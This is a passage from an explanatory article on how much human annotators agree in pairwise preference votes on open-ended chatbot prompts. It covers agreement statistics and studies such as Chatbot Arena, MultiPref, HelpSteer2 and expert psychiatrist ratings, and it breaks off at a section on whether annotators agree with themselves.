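# Low Agreement in Preference Votes on Open-Ended Prompts, and Why Agreement Filters Fail

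## What is a preference vote, and how is agreement between voters measured?

A preference vote is a person's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, or that the two tie. The companies and researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect large numbers of these votes because much of what people ask chatbots has no single correct answer to check responses against. They use the votes to rank competing models and to train new ones. Both uses rest on the assumption that different people shown the same two responses will mostly choose the same one. In practice, agreement varies considerably with the prompt.

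*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a pair of responses that split its annotators, the people who compare or label responses for a dataset. The prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response took 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other took 53 words and left the choice to the wearer's taste. Which response a shopper prefers may depend on how much time they have.

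The necklace question is an open-ended prompt, a request that many different responses can satisfy well. By contrast, "What is 3 times 9 minus 7?" has one correct answer, so anyone who prefers a response of 22 to a response of 20 has made a mistake that a second person can demonstrate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. A rule can verify an answer in mathematics or competitive programming, but no rule can verify the creativity, pace or plot of an engaging story. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, annotators disagreed about two responses to a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", which one response declined to evaluate and the other tried to interpret.

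Open-ended prompts are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. "Write a metaphor about time" is an open-ended prompt. The models they tested mostly wrote that time is a river and sometimes that time is a weaver, and it is hard to say what would make either answer correct.

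### How people cast the votes

The best-known public source of votes is a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how voting works. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. The visitor can vote for one response, "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting before voting if the first answers are not enough to decide. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, from November 2026, still describes the same steps. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the official rankings.

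Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over scoring because they thought it unlikely that so many strangers would follow one grading standard. The site does not try to impose one. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and LMArena reassured newcomers that everyone votes differently, "and that's okay". This instruction is sensible for someone with a real request, but the resulting vote is a subjective judgment that depends on the voter's tastes, aims or values as well as on the response.

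Each visitor brings a new prompt, so a pair of responses usually receives only one vote. To measure agreement between voters, a researcher has to show the same pair to several people.

Paid annotation projects routinely do this. For HelpSteer3-Preference, an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues required three to five independent annotators for every pair. Each annotator rated the pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with two "slightly better" options in between, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The scale had no tie, but annotators could mark that neither response was valid. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Annotators could search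 the internet but not consult a language model.

Paid annotators have more guidance than visitors to Arena, and someone checks their work. But the prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference came from other people's conversations, so an annotator who compares the two necklace answers has to guess what the person who asked wanted.

### From votes to scores

Leaderboards and training pipelines usually turn votes into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor one score *s* and ties the chance of winning to the difference between scores:

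P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another leads it by about 0.41. An analyst builds a ranking by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst can fix one model's score at zero and measure the rest from there. Arena uses this method today, and LMArena has released the code behind its leaderboards.

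In training, the same formula applies to single responses. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its developers adjust it until the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one annotators preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

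The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the individual voter. Suppose 60% of votes favor the long necklace answer. Every voter may lean slightly toward it, or 60% of people may firmly want detail while 40% firmly want brevity. Bradley-Terry assigns the same lead of 0.41 in both cases. Its basic form also doesn't allow for ties. Chiang and colleagues note that their approach extends to ties, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded pairs whose average preference rounded to zero from reward-model training.

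### Unreliable votes and unsettled questions

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three sources of poor votes on open platforms. *Apathetic* votes come from visitors who click more or less at random, since they come for free access to the models and have no incentive to judge carefully. *Adversarial* votes come from people who want to push a particular model up the ranking. *Arbitrary* votes come from sincere users who face a question without a settled answer, such as which of two replies to "How can the education system be improved?" is better. Zhao and colleagues supported the last category with a small study of careful student annotators, and simulated how apathetic and adversarial votes affect a ranking.

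They do not regard arbitrary votes as noise. They argue that if the strongest models all do about equally well on a large share of real requests, the leaderboard should reflect that. But they use "arbitrary" both for votes based on subjective preference and for votes between responses that are hard to tell apart in any meaningful way. A person who always wants short answers, and picks the 53-word reply for that reason, is not voting arbitrarily from her own point of view.

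It helps to keep apart four things that often go under the name of noise:

- A **slip** is the error of an attentive person, who overlooks a false claim or presses the wrong button and would change the vote if someone pointed it out.
- **Carelessness** is voting without real attention to the responses. The result may look random, though a person who always clicks on the left is careless in a perfectly regular way.
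- A **stable difference of taste** divides people who have read both responses properly and would each vote the same way next week.
- A **judgment with nothing settled behind it** is also sincere, but the same voter might well choose the other response on another day.

Survey researchers have long known about the last of these. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, often correlated poorly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion on the question. Later psychologists found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Ghafouri and colleagues call the absence of any real preference a "non-attitude" and a preference formed on the spot a "constructed preference". They accept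 that annotators often hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they expect problems mainly with prompts that depend on values or have no obvious standard.

They also describe a case that is hard to place among the four. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each votes consistently, so the disagreement looks exactly like a difference of taste, but a better-worded instruction might remove it.

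The distinctions matter because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which has a structure that a model can learn. Extra votes will average out slips, but on a matter of taste they only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each taste.

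### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who vote by tossing a coin also match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but voted independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

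Take two annotators who compare the same 100 pairs of responses. Each chooses response A half the time.

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1 chooses A** | 30 | 20 |
| **Annotator 1 chooses B** | 20 | 30 |

The two voters agree on 30 + 30 = 60 pairs, so p_o is 0.60. By chance, both would choose A on a quarter of the pairs and both would choose B on another quarter, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

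Very different voting behavior could produce this table and its kappa of 0.20. Two annotators might see the same clear winner in 20 pairs and choose at random on the other 80, which would give about 60 matches. Two others might have firm, repeatable preferences on all 100 pairs and happen to agree on 60.

On a graded scale, a gap between "slightly better" and "better" is less serious than a gap between opposite ends, so quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which votes were included. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after keeping the three annotations per pair that lay closest together and dropping pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. For an earlier Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives 0.706 for ratings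 of helpfulness, again after similar pruning. Zhang and colleagues put the contested items back and obtained 0.389 for HelpSteer2, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Pruning may not explain the whole drop from 0.706 to 0.389, because Zhang and colleagues used the difference between two ratings instead of single ratings.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. For each item, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree, then averages that share over all items. To estimate chance agreement, it pools all the votes and sums the squared shares of each label. When four annotators split two against two, only two of the six pairs agree. If that happened on every item, with A and B equally popular overall, Fleiss' kappa would be (0.33 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about −0.33. Annotators who voted at random would be expected to score higher, because three or four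 of them would sometimes choose the same label by luck. Four conscientious annotators can therefore produce a negative kappa if the prompts divide them evenly.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among the annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the analyst can define how far apart any two labels are. In the example of the 100 pairs, alpha is 0.204, slightly above kappa because of a small correction for sample size. The choice of distance can affect alpha more than this correction does. When Zhang and colleagues labeled the reasons for disagreement in MultiPref, several reasons could apply to one pair. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of reasons as agreement, was 0.59. Alpha, with partial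 credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 on the same labels.

### Lopsided labels

Kappa can be zero even when two annotators agree almost perfectly. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two annotators check 200 pairs of test situations for *PairPref*, a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's remembered preferences. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5%. Given those acceptance rates, chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. These were accept-or-reject checks, not preference votes, but the arithmetic is the same.

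The same two people judged whether 400 requests sounded natural and answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, but chance would have given 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On the question of whether a preference applied in a given situation, where yes and no were about equally common, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. The near-zero kappa on the first question means that agreement on the common label is no evidence that the annotators can agree on the exceptions, not that they disagree often.

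This problem can arise in preference votes from a seemingly minor choice about how to record the winner. Suppose two annotators compare a strong model with a weak one, and each favors the strong model on 90% of prompts, independently of the other. They agree 82% of the time. If the analyst records the winner by model, chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the analyst records the winner as "left" or "right", and the site has shuffled the positions, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The votes are the same in both cases, but the first kappa shows that the annotators agree no more than chance about *which* prompts the weak model wins, while the second shows that they tend to prefer the same response.

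### What to do with ties

Measured agreement between two annotators can be high or low depending on whether a tie from one and a winner from the other counts as disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers in language processing to rank machine-written research proposals on ten topics by novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. Ma and colleagues then derived 150 comparisons from the rankings. The two researchers gave the same verdict in 44% of the comparisons. In another 46%, one saw a tie and the other a winner, and in 10% they chose opposite winners. Agreement is therefore 44% if only identical verdicts count, and 90% by what Ma and colleagues call non-contradiction, which treats everything except opposite winners as compatible.

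Much of the gap between exact agreement (44%) and avoiding contradiction (90%) arises because one annotator called far more ties. That annotator called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the other in at most 17%. On clarity, they matched exactly only 20% of the time but never contradicted each other. The 90% overstates agreement somewhat, because a tie never counts as a contradiction, and an annotator who called everything a tie would reach 100%. If one person tied on 60% of comparisons and the other on 10%, and both otherwise chose at random, they would still avoid contradiction 82% of the time. The 44% is a strict measure, since it counts "about equal" against "slightly better" as a complete failure. With only ten topics, its 95% interval runs from 30% to 58%.

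Other annotators show such habits too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on expert judgments of aesthetic quality, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who tied more agreed less with the consensus. The paper takes this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but the annotators who tied more may equally have been more candid about close calls.

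When annotators cannot vote for a tie, as in Wang and colleagues' study, those who find two responses equal must pick one, and some of their indifference will appear in the data as disagreement. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response can also make agreement look like disagreement. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 votes per pair, use this rule in one of their measures, which defines disagreement as 1 minus the larger camp's share of the votes, with half the ties added to that camp. A pair that all 25 people call a tie scores 0.50, which is higher than the 0.48 for a 13–12 split.

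## How much do careful annotators agree on open-ended prompts, and over what do they differ?

### Four students and a set of open questions

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on open-ended prompts among four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language processing and committed to thoughtful work. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers whenever something was unclear. The prompts came from Researchy Questions, a collection of questions that call for several perspectives, such as the one about improving the education system. The answers came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4o, and two Meta models, Llama-3-8B and the larger, stronger Llama-3-70B.

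The students rated five aspects of the responses (thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style) and did not cast overall votes. Earlier studies had already reported low agreement when people were asked only which text is better, and Zhao and colleagues wanted a better-defined task. If the vagueness of "better" were the whole problem, the students should have agreed more on these narrower questions.

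The table below gives Fleiss' kappa for each pair of models and each aspect. The published values run from −12.15 to 27.16, with no stated unit. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so these values must be in hundredths, and the table divides them by 100.

| Models | Thesis | Organization | Reasoning | Perspectives | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | −0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
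| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The 20 kappa values average 0.06. If the students were choosing between two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.06 would mean that any two of them agreed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

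The individual values deserve much less weight than the average. Reasoning has both the highest and the lowest kappa in the table, depending on which models the students were judging, and this looks more like sampling error than a fact about reasoning. Zhao and colleagues give no error bars and don't state how many prompts the students judged, in either the text or the appendix. If the students judged 20 prompts per pair of models and the two labels were equally common, four people voting at random would produce kappas with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The values in the table also have a standard deviation of 0.09, so the differences between them may be entirely noise.

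Omissions of this kind are common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) manually reviewed 284 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 to analyze how researchers use human judges to evaluate long texts. It found that papers widely under-report what the judges measured, how they measured it and who the judges were.

Two more things limit how far the result applies to preference votes. Four students from one field are a narrow sample, although one might expect their similar backgrounds to raise agreement. Low agreement on aspects also does not imply equally low agreement on overall votes, because two people may disagree about whether an essay is better organized or better reasoned and still both prefer it.

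### Disagreement in larger datasets

Two datasets with thousands of pairs give a firmer estimate. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. MultiPref used 189 annotators and HelpSteer2 roughly 1,000, and most of the prompts are open-ended requests from real users. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which are well above the students' average but still low. The comparison is loose because the students' kappa may not be weighted.

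Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which preferences "diverge", meaning that annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. MultiPref's annotators stated how strong their preference was. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Preferences diverge on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

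A single dissenter can make a pair diverge, so the share of diverging pairs can be high even among people with identical tastes. Suppose every pair had a clear winner and each annotator chose the wrong response by mistake 10% of the time. At least one of four annotators would dissent on about 34% of pairs, and at least one of three on about 27%. With 25 votes per pair, as Jiang and colleagues collected, at least one annotator would dissent on 93%. The figures of 39% and 24% therefore do not establish that tastes differ.

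Kappa is more informative here. In the imaginary dataset with 10% mistakes, it would be about 0.64, more than twice MultiPref's 0.268. Mistakes alone would lower kappa to 0.268 only if annotators chose the wrong response in roughly a quarter of their votes. This calculation is approximate because it ignores ties and degrees of preference. Either the annotators were much less reliable than their selection and pay would suggest, or they wanted different things.

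### What annotators disagree about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with diverging preferences from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way. Several causes can apply to one pair, so the percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset.

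| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
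| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, as with the two necklace answers. Earlier research found that annotators favor longer responses on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

Other differences of style are just as ordinary. One user asked how Chongqing hot pot differs from Chengdu hot pot, and received one answer as a numbered list and another under headings. Another user asked for an explanation of "Schrodinger's cat", a term they had overheard. One response mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other described more generally the absurd consequences of applying the theory. Readers who know some physics may well be more likely to prefer the first.

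Underspecified prompts are a different problem, because the annotators may disagree about the task itself. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database program. In one response, the model described itself in the first person as a robust and scalable server. The other response showed the line where a user would type a database command. Both are ways of pretending to be a server, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the user wanted. The user could have resolved this ambiguity by adding a sentence, but clarifying the necklace question would not make everyone like long answers.

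How often the refusal categories appear depends heavily on where the prompts come from. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to train models to be harmless, which probably explains why disputes over safety and styles of refusal are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. When a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one response rejected the idea and the other offered a list. Annotators who disagree about this pair may differ over how to treat animals or whether a chatbot should lecture its users.

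Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. For example, one response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, to someone who wanted to find a generator of a mathematical group. One annotator may miss an error while another notices it but thinks the rest of the response makes up for it, so not all of these disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. If the percentages are based on 100 pairs per dataset, the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 9–22% for MultiPref and 17–33% for HelpSteer2.

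Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their examples make this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from their own reading of each pair, and they labeled only pairs that had divided the annotators. Pairs on which everyone agrees also differ in length and format. Without the same labels for those pairs, it is hard to know how often a difference in length caused the split and how often it was merely present. If a careless vote had caused the disagreement over the necklace pair, the researchers would still have attributed it to verbosity.

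### Does expertise help?

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained professionals with a detailed scoring guide agree more. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness, the severity of potential harm, and clarity about the limits of what an AI can offer. The guide described each point on each scale. Before they began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing where their scores differed.

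Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from noise or differences between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. Values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

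Agreement was lowest on the factor for boundaries and disclaimers because the experts applied different standards. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. Expert C explained in an interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

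In interviews, the experts also differed more broadly in what they prioritized. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Expert C emphasized that advice suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another. Expert B also said that no objective test exists for a good response. Jafari and colleagues regard the three approaches as legitimate clinical philosophies and doubt that more practice would reconcile them.

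The dispute over disclaimers looks easier to resolve than that. The scoring guide could specify whether a response must include a disclaimer that it comes from an AI. Agreement would rise, but only because whoever wrote the guide had chosen between Expert A's view and Expert C's. The psychiatrists might still disagree about which rule is better for patients.

The low correlations may also exaggerate how often the psychiatrists would split in a preference vote. The measure is lower when one rater is stricter than the others. If one psychiatrist gave every response exactly one point less than another, their scores would never match, yet they would prefer the same response in every comparison. Krippendorff's alpha has the same property, and it was −0.203 for the factor on disclaimers. Different standards are enough to produce a negative value, even if nobody ranks the responses in the opposite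 order, though Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Expert C gave nearly every response a 2 on this factor, and so would have called most comparisons a tie.

The experts differed in more than strictness. Expert B's scores for empathy and good boundaries tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.901. The correlation was 0.397 for Expert A and 0.051 for Expert C. The three evidently had different ideas of how the factors relate, which would affect their votes.

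The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where their scores deviated from their mean by about 0.60 points on average. They disagreed least about responses on attention deficit disorder, where the average deviation was 0.46. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, so agreement was lowest on some of the subjects where a bad response could do the most damage. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, the study cannot show how common each clinical philosophy is. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from individual inconsistency, which can't be measured without repeated judgments.

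Experts do not always disagree this much. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each provided 1,050 annotations of conversations and mostly agreed. One was a senior professor of communication, and another had trained with that professor. By contrast, Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations. Experts who trained together may agree because they share a school of thought, and their agreement is of limited help if the chatbot's users think differently. The paper considers some disagreements reasonable even among the communication experts, and advises against treating their labels as ground truth.

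### Studies that report high agreement

The best-known evidence that voters do agree comes from Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the original visitors' votes in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 90% of the comparisons with Llama-2-13B and 79% of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

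These rates are less impressive given how often GPT-4 Turbo won. Visitors and experts favored it in 76% to 89% of comparisons, so many of their votes would match by chance. The table compares the observed agreement with the agreement that the win rates alone would produce. The kappas are approximate because they were calculated as if every comparison had a winner.

| GPT-4 Turbo against | Judges | Observed agreement | Agreement from win rates alone | Kappa |
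|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

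The validation is good evidence that visitors and experts agree about which model is better overall, but much weaker evidence that they agree about individual prompts. In comparisons against Llama-2-13B, visitors matched the first expert slightly less often than the win rates alone would predict.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts that have no single correct answer, where a judge could reasonably favor either response. They attribute most of the remaining gap between experts and visitors to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked false claims. This explanation fits the comparisons with Llama-2-13B, where the experts agreed with each other more than with the visitors. It fits the other set less well, because there the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the first expert.

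*TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people who judged 300 pairs of responses, and cites 60% to 75% for comparison. Each pair came from two different language models. If one model was usually better, part of this agreement may have the same explanation as Arena's.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the highest figure. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967, with no pair below 0.939. The reliability of a single annotator works out to about 0.965, compared with 0.269 on the same scale for the psychiatrists with all their factors pooled.

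But the task was very different. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and half were at most 77 characters long. The questions covered factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and writing equally, so many had answers annotators could check. A model this small often fails outright, and people can easily tell a failed answer from a passable one. Even so, 0.967 is surprisingly high for independent scores on such a fine scale, and Tiwari does not say who the annotators were or how they were recruited.

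### One study with both results

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal practice of trying out models on one's own tasks. They had language models rewrite standard programming problems to suit a particular kind of user, such as a beginner who wants clear explanations or an advanced developer who wants concise technical answers. Six graduate students compared responses to the original and the rewritten prompts. Two students chose the same winner 94% of the time on the original prompts (kappa 0.80), but 40% of the time on the rewritten ones (kappa −0.17).

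The study's design does not support the conclusion that people agree on standard prompts and disagree on personal ones. The students read a description of the user and judged which response would serve that person better, without considering correctness, rather than voting by their own tastes. The researchers had also removed long responses and comparisons on which language models acting as judges did not largely agree, which left 667 of 1,196 comparisons to sample from. That selection favors agreement, so the 94% is not an estimate for an ordinary mix of prompts.

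The 40% figure is even less reliable, as Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge. The study had only 32 comparisons, and it calculated agreement on personalized prompts from 24 pairings of students. Two comparisons went to all six students, and judging by the counts, one of these accounts for 15 of the 24 pairings. Disagreement over a single pair of responses could therefore have produced most of the result.

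The students also found the work exhausting. They found it hard to judge whether a response met technical requests that they did not share or fully understand. Personalized prompts also tend to produce longer responses, and several students said they sometimes skimmed the longest ones and relied on rules of thumb. So some of the disagreement on personalized prompts may come from fatigue, even among volunteers who set out to be careful.

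The students who judged the original prompts agreed on the overall winner 94% of the time, but on individual qualities such as clarity or fit with the user's workflow they agreed only 55% of the time. Much of the difference came from ties. When Itzhak and colleagues left out every judgment in which either student saw a tie, agreement on the individual qualities rose to 79%. So the four computer science students' near-zero kappas on ratings by aspect may understate how often they would have chosen the same overall winner. The gap between 94% and 55% also calls for caution, because the researchers had filtered the comparisons for agreement on the overall winner but not on each quality.

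### What makes agreement higher or lower

Agreement depends partly on whether a prompt gives people a standard they already share. Itzhak and colleagues asked 51 people, most of them technical users of AI, how they judge a model's output. 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% fit with their own workflow. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to prefer a correct response to a wrong one, but the choice between two correct responses depends on criteria that fewer people share.

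Results on Arena prompts from different subjects are consistent with this. Chiang and colleagues used a language model to judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts per subject. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python, where code either runs or doesn't, but only 53% on movie recommendations. A weak model has fewer ways to fail visibly at recommending a film than at writing a game. However, these were not human votes, and a nearly even split does not prove that individual comparisons were close.

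A large gap in quality should also help people agree, and the study by Zhao and colleagues provides weak evidence that it does. Kappa averages 0.10 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.08 for the two Llamas, and the models in each of these pairs differ clearly in strength. It averages 0.03 and 0.01 for the two more evenly matched pairs. However, all four averages are low, and differences this small may be due to chance.

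In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks compared pairs of arguments for persuasiveness. Any two of them agreed 56% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. The paper also grouped the pairs by how far apart a language model had placed the two arguments. People agreed 58% of the time when that gap was small, 52% when it was medium and 58% when it was large. People may not agree more about arguments of very different quality, or the model's large gaps may not match the differences people see.

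Open-ended prompts don't always divide people sharply. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which prompts produce divisive responses and applied it to a collection of real requests. A question about how governments could encourage walkable cities, which is as open-ended as the question about education, was among the three prompts it ranked least divisive. Two leading models had given similar answers to that question, each listing strategies. The prompts ranked most divisive included requests that some models refused and others fulfilled.

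These are predictions, not votes, but they help separate two kinds of low agreement that can produce equally low kappa. If two lists of strategies are about equally good, people forced to choose will often choose differently, though few will mind which one wins. If one response refuses a request and the other fulfills it, people may split just as evenly but feel strongly about their choice.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies to people seeking emotional support for how much each reply soothes, reframes or endorses. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, though with so few replies the true value for endorsing could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. These ratings describe what a reply does, and two experts who agree that a reply is soothing can still disagree about whether the person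 needed to be soothed.

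## Do annotators agree with themselves?

When two annotators choose different responses, a researcher can learn more about the disagreement by showing each of them the same pair again. If both repeat their choices, they have different tastes, and each vote reflects that annotator's preference. If they often switch, some of the disagreement comes from each annotator's own inconsistency, and some votes don't reflect a settled preference.

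Self-consistency also limits how much agreement to expect between people, because two voters with identical leanings will agree with each other only as often as each agrees with herself.

### The arithmetic of a repeated vote

Suppose a voter picks response A over response B with probability *p* each time she sees the pair, whatever she picked before. She repeats her choice if she picks A twice or B twice:

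P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

| Probability of picking A | Chance of repeating the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

A voter who prefers one response 60% of the time will repeat her vote only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A repetition rate of 68% implies that *p*, the probability that a voter picks her usual choice, is about 0.8, so she votes against it about one time in five.

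An average over many pairs is harder to interpret. Voters would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Showing every pair four times would help distinguish the two explanations, because voters who lean 80–20 on every pair would split two against two on 15% of pairs, while voters with a mixture of firm and random choices would do so on 24%. Three showings would not be enough, since both explanations predict three identical choices on 52% of pairs.

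Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of those studies repeated items within a single session, when annotators may remember their first answer. Two of the 56 varied the time between judgments, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer gaps. Interest in using repeated items as a quality check has increased since, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes them as a way to monitor preference annotators.

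### What happens when people judge again

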